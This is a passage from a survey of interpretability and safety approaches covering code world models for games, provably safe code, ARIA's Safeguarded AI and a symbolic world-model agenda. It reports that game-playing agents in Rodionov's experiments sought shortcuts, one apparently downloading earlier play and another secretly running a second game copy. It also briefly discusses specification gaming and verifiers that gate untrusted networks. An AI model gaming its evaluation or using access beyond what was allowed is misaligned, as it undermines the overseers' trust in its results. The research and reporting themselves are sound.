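The copy is approximate. Suppose the original layer adds 2.0 to one of the numbers in a token's list and the active features add 1.7. The researchers add the missing 0.3 to the graph as an error term, so that the graph's output matches the model's. Nobody knows what the error terms stand for, so the explanation has a gap wherever an error term has a large effect.

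The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. It can show that information about "Sally" reached the last token, but not why the head picked "Sally". Gao and colleagues call this one of the method's two main weaknesses. The other is that the general connections between features are too noisy to read, so researchers must build a new graph for each prompt. Later work at Anthropic has explained some attention patterns in terms of features. Gao and colleagues' circuits avoid both problems, but they come from tiny models trained for the purpose, whereas Anthropic applied circuit tracing to the kind of model it sells.

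### Readable steps built into the model

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that studying a finished model from outside comes too late, because large copies of the model, like Anthropic's, are too expensive to run inside a product, and an explanation that arrives after a model has acted can't prevent the action. Yang wants models to compute their answers through intermediate steps that people can read and change. A neural network would fill in each step, and everything after it would depend on its contents.

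Yang's example is a customer asking for a refund. If a customer wrote that a €40 kettle arrived broken, the network might fill in "reason: damaged" and "price: 40", and a rule would set the refund at €40. If the network misread the price as 400, a check against the order record could stop the payment, and a person could correct the number without knowing why the network misread it.

Yang argues that the reasoning language models write out doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't reliably reflect the computation that produces the answer. Yang also rejects making every part of a model readable. If each dimension of a model's internal space could stand for only one concept, the model could hold only as many concepts as the space has dimensions, whereas superposition allows vastly more.

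Yang admits that existing systems of this kind mostly use small networks and handle one narrow task. One of them, NLProlog, answers questions by chaining logical steps and uses a network to detect when two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Scaling this up would require symbols for everything a language model can talk about. The Cyc project began writing such a collection by hand in the 1980s but never covered that much. Designers would also have to decide which knowledge belongs in rules and which in the network, a division much like Chollet's between exact structure and similarity.

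### How far this is from a leading model

Replacing a quarter of GPT-2's attention patterns removes about 4% of the weights in its layers. Replacing four of Qwen's feed-forward layers reduces the model's memory by 10.7% and raises its perplexity by 24%. By a rough calculation, if researchers could do both in one model without further loss of performance, about 85% of it would still consist of weights that nobody can interpret. The largest model in these experiments had about 3 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

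Sparse training would cover the whole model, but it is prohibitively expensive. By the ratios Gao and colleagues give, a sparse model would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the ordinary model cost $100 million, the sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and running it would cost more by a similar factor. These ratios come from small models, and better methods may lower them.

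Having people do all the reading would also take too much labour. If each feature took one researcher a day, a thousand researchers would need about 120 years to get through the 30 million that Amodei reported for one medium-sized model. Language models can do this work much more cheaply. Hayes and colleagues used them to produce a program for each attention head at about nine cents per head, but most of the programs didn't describe the heads well.

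Gao and colleagues suggest two more modest goals. One is a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could reveal patterns to look for in larger models. The other is a sparse copy of a leading model that covers only one kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, in which case even a perfectly sparse model would be too complicated to understand.

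## Game worlds modelled in code that language models write

Language models are good at writing readable code, although researchers have made little progress in turning the models themselves into such code. Several groups now have these neural networks write readable programs that predict how a game behaves. Such a program is a world model, the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings change, including in response to its own actions.

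### A game as a list of rules

Imagine a corridor of five cells: two of bare floor, one with a key, a locked door and a wall. The player starts at the left end and can only step right. This Python function models the game:

```
def step(world, action):
    here = world["player"]
    ahead = world["cells"][here + 1]
    if action == "right" and ahead == "floor":
        world["player"] = here + 1
    if action == "right" and ahead == "key":
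        world["player"] = here + 1
        world["keys"] += 1
        world["cells"][here + 1] = "floor"
    if action == "right" and ahead == "door" and world["keys"] > 0:
        world["keys"] -= 1
        world["cells"][here + 1] = "floor"
```

Each `if` line is a condition, and the indented lines below it are the effect. Four moves right take the player to where the door was: two to reach the key, one to unlock the door and one to walk through. A planner, a search program like the one in a chess engine, can find these moves by running the code, without making a move in the real game. If the author had left out `world["keys"] > 0`, the planner would try to open doors without a key, and a person could find the mistake by reading one line.

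A language model can translate a game's written rules into code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), the model receives the rules and some recorded games, writes the code, and corrects it using tests generated from the recordings. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats this for noughts and crosses and Connect Four. At Connect Four, a search that used the program beat the same language model choosing its own moves by 29 games to 1, and the paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. But the paper reports that a program can pass every test of its predictions and still lose. This could happen, for example, if the search for the most promising moves reaches positions that the recorded games don't cover, where the code is wrong.

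### One life in Crafter

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, had language models work out the rules of a game from a single attempt at playing it. The game, Crafter, resembles Minecraft: the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, and fights zombies and skeletons that move partly at random. In the researchers' system, OneLife, a language model plays the game, because a player that moves at random dies too soon to see much. The model has no score to maximise and is told to discover as many of the game's mechanisms as it can.

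OneLife then has a language model propose many small laws to explain each recorded step. If a zombie hits the player, one law covers the player's loss of health and another covers the zombie's movement, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the other. Like the rules for the corridor, each law is a piece of Python with a condition and an effect. For example, if the player faces stone, uses the action "Do" and carries a pickaxe, the player gains one stone.

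Laws can contradict each other, so OneLife gives each one an adjustable weight. It raises the probability that a law assigns to an outcome to the power of the law's weight, multiplies the results for all the laws that apply, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose one law predicts that a zombie steps towards the player, and another that it stays put. With invented probabilities:

| Zombie's next move | Chasing law | Staying law | Combined, weights 1 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 0.5 |
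|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the player | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Stays put | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Away from the player | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

If the recorded zombies moved towards the player about two-thirds of the time, the weights in the last column fit better. OneLife finds such weights with a method related to gradient descent. It adjusts only the weights of laws that made a prediction about the thing observed, so a zombie's step has no effect on the weight of a law about pickaxes.

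To test the model, the researchers mixed the true next state of the game with false ones, such as a state in which a creature had teleported, and had the model rank them. They compared OneLife with *PoE-World* (2025), an earlier method that also combines many small programs. Both methods used OneLife's recorded play and laws, so they differed only in how the weights were set. On average, OneLife ranked the true state higher than PoE-World did in 16 of 23 scenarios, each of which tests one mechanism, such as collecting coal.

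| Method | How often the true state came first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| PoE-World's way of setting weights | 10.8% |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 18.7% |

The best model still ranked the true state first less than one time in five. When it generated the next state itself, its prediction needed nearly nine corrections on average, and fitting the weights didn't reduce that number.

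OneLife did better at choosing between plans. The researchers wrote two plans for each of three tasks and ran them in both the real game and the learned model. In one task, the player could mine stone immediately or first gather wood and make a pickaxe. The model correctly predicted no stones for the first plan and three for the second. In another, making a sword before fighting raised the damage per second from 1.0 to 2.0, while the model predicted 1.67 without the sword and 2.03 with it. The model ranked the better plan higher in all three tasks, although some plans took more than 30 steps. The test is small, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

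OneLife's researchers rebuilt Crafter to supply its complete state as structured text, including the position of every creature and everything the player carries, so the system also never had to interpret images.

### Learning the rules from pictures

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses the interactive ARC-AGI-3 games. The system receives only coloured grids and a list of possible actions, and later levels add new objects and rules.

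In OPINE-World, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 plays and another writes the code. The code has four parts: one turns the picture into a list of objects, one predicts the effects of actions, one recognises the goal, and one plans. The two agents work in a loop:

1. The acting agent makes a move, and the system compares the new picture with the program's prediction.
2. If they differ, the agent abandons its plan. It may make up to five more moves to collect related failures.
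3. The writing agent revises the code until it reproduces every step recorded so far. The system rejects code that looks up the recording instead of predicting.
4. After every third round of revision, another language model checks the code for faults that the recording can't reveal, such as numbers that fit only the current layout.

Each failed prediction is a counterexample that the next version of the program has to handle. In the researchers' example, a player tries to move right ten times and succeeds six times. The games involve no chance, so mixed results mean that the code is missing a condition. All six successes came when there was no wall on the right, and all four failures came when there was one. The system keeps counts like these for each combination of object type and action, and directs the acting agent towards combinations with few or mixed results.

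The official score compares how many actions a system and a typical person take, and a system that needs twice as many for a level gets a quarter of the credit. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on its own and 78.4% with OPINE-World, which completed 20 games. Without the counts, OPINE-World scored 58.2% and completed 12 games, mostly because the agent kept rearranging familiar objects and never tried the interaction it needed.

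*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a simpler agent that also keeps a Python model and checks it against everything it has seen. The agent regularly rewrites the model to replace special cases with general rules. Courtis and colleagues report that it scored 63.7% under the same conditions. Rodionov found large differences between runs. On one game, GPT-5.5 scored 9%, while the older GPT-5.4 had scored 50%.

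The best networks no longer need a system like this to play well. GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and did much worse when it could keep only visible notes. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The gap suggests that its readable notes left out much of what helped it play. In a different test, where it could run code, Astra wrote separate programs for a maze, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions.

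### How much play the programs need

PoE-World learned from less than a minute of recorded play and handled unseen levels of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In one experiment, Courtis and colleagues gave OPINE-World's program-writing agent 757 recorded actions from a single game. They tested the resulting program on 100,000 unseen steps, giving it the true objects before each one. Over five runs, the programs predicted 83.9% of the steps exactly.

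Neural world models usually need much more data than world models written in code. The transformer that predicted orbits, for example, trained on ten million simulated solar systems. But neither Khan and colleagues nor Courtis and colleagues trained a neural world model on the same gameplay, so their papers don't measure the difference. The language model also uses knowledge from its own training. OneLife's law for mining stone accepts a wooden, stone or iron pickaxe, which nobody could learn from mining one stone. That knowledge probably came from text about Minecraft, which has similar rules.

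A rule about moving right works in every level with the same kind of player, but not in a game where the player moves differently. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a trade-off between learned networks, which imitate their environments closely but are hard to verify, and programs, which are easier to verify and reuse but have to be made separately for each environment.

### Reading and repairing the code

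One of OneLife's laws lets a wounded player recover until health reaches 20, although health in Crafter never gets that high. A person can spot this mistake and correct it by changing one number. In a neural world model, the same mistake would be spread over many weights.

Courtis and colleagues measured how much work repairs took when they altered a game that OPINE-World had already modelled, and when later levels added something new:

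| Change to the game | Lines of code changed | Share of the program | Rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors slide in a different direction | 5 | 0.75% | 2 |
| The timer counts every third move instead of every second | 100 | 16% | 4 |
| A new level adds objects and rules | 108 | 26% | 4.7 |

The door repair needed little editing because the program was well organised. When the researchers made the language model put all the game's rules into one function, the same repair changed 314 lines. The timer needed far more editing than one would expect from the change in the rule.

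The language model made all these repairs, so the system still depends on a network whenever the game changes. People might be able to make some of them, but neither group tested how well people could read or edit the programs.

We also learn little about a language model by reading the program it wrote. When Rodionov audited what the agents did in early versions of his experiment, he found that they sometimes looked for shortcuts. One appears to have downloaded a record of earlier play from the internet, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without using up its turns. He then closed the loopholes.

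### Chance, cameras and untested places

OneLife can handle randomness but needs the game's state as text, while OPINE-World can work from pictures but only in games without randomness. If a skeleton moved at random, its varying behaviour would look to OPINE-World's code-writing agent like evidence of a missing condition, and the agent could search for that condition indefinitely. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous worlds would require significant extensions.

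The pictures in ARC-AGI-3 are also easy to interpret, because they consist of flat coloured cells. *Mind-Studio* (2026) models Atari games in code, but relies on a separate tool to identify the objects. Even then, hidden conditions and random obstacles make the games harder to model. For realistic images, *Code World Model* (2026) uses a coding agent to keep track of the world in a program and a neural network to turn that into video. People can inspect the program's record of where things are, but not how the network draws them.

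A program that reproduces every recorded step can still be wrong about an object the player has never touched. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts there. He proposes that a formal verifier, a program that checks whether a model satisfies a precise requirement, should mark such a route as uncertified. He also wants language models to write world models in a language that verifiers can process. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

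### Programs too large for one person

The programs that OPINE-World wrote for a single small game averaged about 1,000 lines and 61 functions. A programmer could read one in a day. A commercial game engine, the software that handles physics, graphics and sound for many games, can have millions of lines, and nobody understands all of it. Teams can still work on it because the code has separate parts with descriptive names, tests that show when a change breaks something, and records of why earlier programmers made their changes. A programmer new to the code can find out why a door in the game sticks without reading the code that plays music.

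Code world models benefit from some of the same practices. OPINE-World keeps notes in English on rejected explanations and open questions. When Courtis and colleagues removed these notes, accuracy on unseen steps fell from 83.9% to 66.9%. In a separate test, the agents needed 438 actions to clear the first three levels without the notes and 217 with them. But imposing a tidy structure can also reduce accuracy, which fell to 64.4% when the researchers required separate rules for each type of object, because many effects involve several objects at once.

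Such interactions become a bigger problem as a world grows, because ten types of object form 45 pairs and a thousand types form 499,500. A game's designers can decide that most pairs do nothing, but someone modelling a real street has to find out which ones matter. The designers also decide how the game's doors behave, whereas a world model has to match doors that already exist. Crafter and the ARC-AGI-3 games were a favourable test because they are programs that people wrote, so a readable model of each was certain to exist. That isn't certain for a street, let alone for the whole world, which some safety researchers would like to model in this way.

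Growth also increases the computation needed to write the code. Each revision has to agree with everything recorded so far, so the language model goes over the old evidence repeatedly. Across the 25 games, OPINE-World's writing agent worked for 174 hours in total, and a single game could use up to 2 billion tokens.

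## Two proposals for a final system that is not a neural network

The game programs in the last section were readable, but a language model had to write and repair them. Some AI safety researchers want a system that is as capable as a leading language model but contains no neural network when it runs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would let a network learn, turn what it has learned into code, and prove that the code is safe. Thane Ruthenis would compress data about the world directly into a description that people can read. Nobody has built either system.

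### From a network to proven code

Tegmark, whose group later developed MIPS, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, describe their plan in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task requires.
2. Write a specification for the program.
3. Write a program that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the program meets it.

Neural networks already do the first step better than people for tasks such as translation, but they store the result in weights. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to control the specification, with help from AI, while machines write the program and the proof. Each program would carry its proof, an idea called proof-carrying code that George Necula developed in the 1990s, and computers would run a program only after checking its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful systems of this kind not to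 be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks far too messy for anyone to verify, but they admit that this view is controversial.

They don't think the change would make the system less capable. They attribute the power of neural networks to "differentiability", not "inscrutability". A function is differentiable if we can calculate how its output responds to a tiny change in each of its numbers, as gradient descent requires. Programs, like formulas, don't allow such small steps, so networks have a huge advantage in learning. The researchers argue that after training, a network is only one way of organising a calculation, and that ordinary code can run as efficiently on the same chips.

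The argument assumes that some program of manageable size can do what the network does, and that somebody can find it. Both were true for the planets, where the formula predicted better than the network it came from. But in chess, Stockfish's programmers never wrote an evaluation function by hand as good as the network. Anyone can copy a network's weights into a Python file and get the same behaviour, but proving anything about the file would be as hard as proving it about the network.

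Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get the code. A language model could express its knowledge as code, much as a scientist can state the law for falling objects without being able to read her own brain. They worry that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to do this for all its knowledge, since only people do it well so far. By the time such an AI exists, it could be too late to make AI safe this way. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and extract the algorithms, as MIPS did for small networks.

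### A proof about a taxi fare

Suppose several passengers share a taxi, and the firm wants to split the fare in whole euros. This program gives each of them one euro to pay at a time until too little is left to go round:

```
def split(fare, people):
    share = 0
    left = fare
    while left >= people:
        share = share + 1
        left = left - people
    return share, left
```

With a fare of €17 and five people, `left` goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, so each person pays €3 and €2 is left over. The specification requires that the shares and the remainder add up to the fare (people × share + left = fare), and that the remainder is at least zero and smaller than the number of people.

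Testing can confirm this for some fares, but a proof covers every fare of zero or more and every group of at least one person. It relies on a fact that holds every time the computer reaches the `while` line: people × share + left = fare, and `left` is not negative. Programmers call such a fact a loop invariant. The proof takes three steps:

1. At the start, the share is 0 and `left` equals the fare, so the sum is right.
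2. Each round adds one euro to everybody's share and subtracts the same total from `left`, so the sum doesn't change. The round only happens if `left` is at least as large as `people`, so `left` can't become negative.
3. `left` falls by at least 1 each round and can't go below zero, so the loop must end. It ends only when `left` is smaller than `people`, which is the last thing we had to prove.

A tool like Dafny, the language Michaud and colleagues used to verify their addition program, can check these steps mechanically. The programmer often has to supply the invariant, which is the hard part. For example, "`left` is never negative" is true on every round, but it isn't enough to prove that the money adds up.

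Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search through strings of symbols. If each line of a 20-line proof could be any of ten steps, there would be 100 billion billion candidates, but checking one of them means reading only 20 lines. If a machine can split the proof into two ten-line halves and prove each separately, it has only 20 billion candidates to search. They cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore trust a proof written by an AI, even one that no person can follow, if they trusted the checker and understood the specification.

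But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the firm had required only that people × share + left = fare, a program that always set the share to 0 and left the whole fare unpaid would have met the specification, and the proof would have been valid.

### Keeping the network behind a checker

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader plan with Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. It doesn't require anyone to replace the neural network.

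Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a water tank 100 cm deep. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 3 cm a minute when the pump is on and never rises when it is off. The specification is that the water must never pass 100 cm. A verifier between the network and the pump allows "on" only if the water is at 97 cm or lower. At 98 cm, the water could reach 101 cm within a minute, so the pump stays off. By the same kind of reasoning as with the fare, we can show without reading the network's weights that the tank can't overflow, even if the network is badly trained or is trying to cause a flood.

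If rain also runs into the tank, the proof is still valid, but the tank may overflow. People therefore need to trust the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable if possible. They rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can read are near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models with a proven link to the laws of physics are higher still. One approach they suggest is to have language models write the world model as programs with probabilities in them, much as OneLife did for Crafter.

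The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. The researchers compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

They argue for putting the effort into the world model instead of the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than any method of playing chess well, so a readable model of the world may be much easier to make than a readable system that acts well in it. They say that only experience can show whether this is true in a given field. Chess is a favourable example because people invented its rules, as they did for the games in the last section. Many researchers share the goal, but it remains distant. Delgrange, who wants agents to learn world models that a verifier can analyse, still described this as a vision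 in 2026, though he cites methods for measuring the error in a learned model.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, directed the programme at first. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", like the verifier in the tank example.

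The programme had set aside £18 million to train AI models to do the modelling and proving, but Dalrymple cancelled this in November 2025, just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary progress would soon supply many of the abilities he wanted to pay for. The money went instead to software tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

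Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems but let existing projects finish, including one that is building mathematical models of medicine supply chains. By October 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

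Ammann's team is willing to keep neural networks. If a network controls a power grid, it may not be feasible to prove directly that the grid stays stable, so Ammann proposes what she calls a neural certificate. One kind is a function that gives each state of the grid a number. That number must keep falling until the grid is stable, just as `left` had to keep falling until the loop ended. A second neural network can learn such a function, and a checker can then confirm that the number always falls. The certificate may be as unreadable as the controller, but a person can still rely on the claim that the grid stays stable.

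### How well AI writes proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro base their hopes on progress in automated theorem proving. They report that OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020, and that a system from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. People had already proved all of these theorems, and a theorem is usually much shorter than a specification for a large program.

Proving software correct has usually taken a great deal of human work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which came with a proof that it meets its specification. Ammann describes tests by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But she says the work needed for a proof has grown quickly with the size of the program.

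AI can already write large programs. Ammann cites a 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of tools for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment didn't test whether AI can write proofs. She says that our ability to check software hasn't kept up with AI's ability to write it. The eight cybersecurity projects are meant to find out whether AI can make proofs practical for software that people rely on, so ARIA treats the question as open.

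Dalrymple's favourite test case in 2025 was a firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a computer network. Power grids and air traffic control now use the internet for messages that once travelled on private wires. He also expects proofs to be harder to cheat on than tests. An AI that only has to pass tests may write code that works just for the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

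### Harm is hard to write down

A firewall is a good place to start because we can say precisely what it must do, which is much harder for a requirement not to harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world. "Take an aspirin" is good advice for many people but dangerous for someone with an allergy. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone would have to find those beliefs in its weights.

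Specifying something easier to measure can also fail. If an AI has to keep hospital admissions low, it could succeed by making hospitals harder to reach. A measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises it. People could also train a network to predict what they would call harmful, but this network would usually be unreadable too.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that much of the work can be done without a definition of harm. Some requirements are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in without valid credentials, that a DNA-making machine won't produce certain viruses, or that a computer chip stops running AI unless it keeps receiving new permission. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but we can define what it means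 for a car not to hit anything.

These replies make a good case for proving the things that are easy to specify. They don't support the subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). The main argument for that claim is that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety rule has no proof, there must be some way to break it. That is true in principle, but in practice we usually know only that nobody has found a proof. Checking every state is impractical, since a computer with just 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof would also cover only the computer, so people could still persuade or bribe its users.

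The world model poses a similar problem, because the physical world may be too complicated to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step of a plan. If the verifier has proved the plan safe according to the model, the plan has at least a 90% chance of being safe over 100 steps, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 37% over 1,000. The guarantee accounts for the model's possible errors, but it weakens quickly unless the model is extremely reliable, and somebody has to estimate how reliable it is.

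They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But that AI's model could be in its weights. The transformer in the study by Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits almost perfectly, yet its answers did not yield a consistent law of gravity. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people examine them.

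People are the hardest part to model. The researchers doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. For example, a delivery robot could assume that any pedestrian might step in any direction. This approach is readable and cautious, but the robot might never be allowed to move on a crowded pavement.

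*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof about real-world AGI is feasible. He points out that it would depend on current physics and might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think today's theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI operates, and would require the system to stay within those conditions. Goertzel also worries that such an AI would need an infeasible amount of computation. This objection is harder to dismiss, since Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that models built up from physics would require immense computation.

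### A description of the world in plain code

In *Research Agenda* (2025), posted on LessWrong, independent researcher Ruthenis proposes a process that would turn a large body of data into a world model in a symbolic language, instead of extracting code from a trained network. He says reading the model should be like understanding a vast computer program and learning new physics from a textbook at the same time. The model wouldn't act or have goals. People would use it to find, for example, better methods for understanding neural networks or medical ways to raise human intelligence, which he hopes would help them deal with more dangerous AI.

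Ruthenis proposes looking for the shortest description of the data. Suppose 100 thermometers hang in a school hall, and each shows a temperature such as 18.3 degrees. Written separately, the readings take 300 digits. But they are all close to the temperature of the hall, so we can write that once, in three digits, and use one digit for each thermometer's difference from it, for a total of 103 digits. The compressed version also contains a meaningful quantity, the temperature of the hall, that wasn't explicit in the list. Ruthenis expects a good enough compressor to find cells, people and economies in the same way, as the information that many small parts have in common.

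A neural network also compresses its training data in a sense, but into numbers that we can't read. Ruthenis would therefore measure length in a language that people know, such as Python. Every weight of a neural network would add to the length, so the compressor would avoid large networks if it could find anything shorter. Wu and Tegmark used a similar measure when they counted the bits in a physical theory.

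The compressor might need concepts that people don't have yet. Ruthenis argues that it would have to define them in Python, and that the shortest way would be a chain of small definitions, each using earlier ones. A reader could pick any term, trace it back to ordinary Python, and then work forwards again. Ruthenis expects some trouble with programs that are short because they use obscure tricks, but thinks practical adjustments could fix it. A short program without tricks can also be puzzling, like the halving-and-tripling procedure in the first section.

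### The argument from how people think

Ruthenis believes a readable model of the world is possible because people have one. We can keep only a few things in mind at a time, but we can understand a human body by learning about its organs, then tissues, then cells. Similarly, we can predict how a recession will affect one company without working out what it will do to every other company. He concludes that the world must have a structure that people can understand in small steps, or these methods wouldn't work so well.

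The argument shows that the parts of the world we understand have this structure, but that may be why we understand them. We also know how to do many things that we can't explain. Most people, for example, follow the grammar of their native language without being able to state its rules. Ruthenis concedes that we may be able to grasp parts of our knowledge only by intuition. He would be satisfied with a model that people understood as well as they understand their own picture of the world, but he expects to do better.

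Ruthenis thinks earlier attempts to build AI from symbols failed because they tried to learn by changing one symbolic structure into a slightly better one, and there is no easy path from a wrong structure to the right one. Researchers who make such structures easier to search end up with something close to a neural network. He instead wants a process that produces a symbolic output but could itself use neural networks or anything else. This is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's point about differentiability, and the planetary experiment worked this way on a small scale. His argument explains why the old failures don't rule out his plan, but he leaves open how the process would work.

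He thinks the process could be fast enough because people build their own models of the world with a reasonable amount of resources. He adds that a program in any general programming language can be translated into any other with a fixed amount of extra code. But this applies to a program we already have, so it doesn't help us find a short one. It also doesn't make the program readable, since a few lines of Python can run a neural network of any size.

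### Three unsolved problems

Ruthenis divides the job into three problems and gives a status for each as of September 2025:

| Problem | What it asks | Status, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Given the right small parts, what larger thing do they make up? | Theory well developed, looks highly tractable |
| Truesight | Is this a known thing that looks different this time? | Clear idea, no mathematical definition yet |
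| Dataset-assembly | Which pieces of raw data belong together? | Hardly begun |

Abstraction-learning covers the thermometer example, where we already know that all the readings come from one hall. Parts can share information in several ways. Two thermometers in the hall give us much the same information. But suppose a lamp lights up only when two switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both lets us predict it exactly. Ruthenis wants a mathematical method that separates the information parts share, the information each part adds and the information available only from a combination. He thinks ordinary machine learning could do the rest once researchers have the right definitions.

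Truesight is the problem that the same thing doesn't always appear in the same place. The front page of a newspaper describes different events every day. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so it can't be identified with any fixed set of cells. A program has to try different ways of looking at the data until it recognises something it already knows.

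These two problems depend on each other, because the program needs many examples of gliders to learn what a glider is, but must be able to recognize a glider to find the examples. Dataset-assembly is the problem of first sorting raw data into sets of examples of the same thing. Ruthenis has the fewest ideas about this problem, and a person had already solved it in most of the successful cases so far. Lemos and colleagues, for instance, told their program that the data described 31 bodies and which numbers belonged to which body.

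### What readers objected to

One reader of the post argued that a good world model needs an agent with goals. Someone could spend a lifetime studying the wrinkles in shirts, so a learner needs goals to decide what is worth the effort. Ruthenis answered that people could make that choice by deciding which data to compress. They could also combine concepts themselves when they needed something new, as we can picture a triangular light bulb without having stored one. That may be enough for explaining known data, but inventing something requires searching an enormous number of combinations, which a person would do slowly.

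A commenter who works on program induction, the inference of programs from examples, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field or even a complete solution. Researchers there have used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years, so the commenter asked what Ruthenis could add. Ruthenis replied that a new approach can make a hard problem easy, as when engineers built cars instead of trying to breed horses that could run at 120 km/h. He promised to explain his reasons for optimism privately, partly because a powerful compression method could also help people build dangerous AI. That precaution is sensible, but it keeps outsiders from judging whether he has found such an approach.

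Another reader thought the model itself could be dangerous. People shape much of the world, so an accurate model would have to include them. If it modelled a clever enough person or AI in detail, the simulated version might work out that it was in a simulation and try to influence the people using it. Ruthenis suggested compressing only data about physics or biology, and having the model summarise what people do without simulating their thoughts. The reader doubted that anyone could remove all traces of people from the data, since people decide what to record. A further reply cited a theorem by Shane Legg that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is also too complex to hold in mind, but people still find what they need in it.

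Ruthenis estimated that the work would take three to five years if things went well, or up to a decade. His project's page on Manifund, a website for funding research, records a $40,000 grant from Thomas Larsen, who considered the plan very hard and unlikely to work, but cheap to support and very important if it succeeded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $50,000 in 2026. Ruthenis names two main risks, that no simple process might produce a readable model of the world and that other people might build AGI first.

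### What each plan still needs

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, existing neural networks can do the learning. To match a leading model with proven code, developers would need a way to extract the model's knowledge, and MIPS has done this only for networks that perform one small task. They would also need a specification, but it doesn't have to cover everything the system does. For example, they could prove that a program never reveals a password and use ordinary tests to check how well it translates French.

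The parts of their plan are also useful separately. A proven firewall would protect a power grid even if nobody turns a language model into code, and a verifier can control a network that nobody understands. If extraction fails, a language model can still write programs from what it has learned, but the finished system will lack any skill the model can't express as code.

Ruthenis has further to go because he has to invent the learning process as well as the readable result. He needs solutions to all three of his problems before his compressor can work on raw data, and the compressor would then have to find structure about as well as gradient descent does with billions of weights. But he wouldn't have to take apart a finished network, and he could test the method on a narrow subject long before it could cover the whole world.

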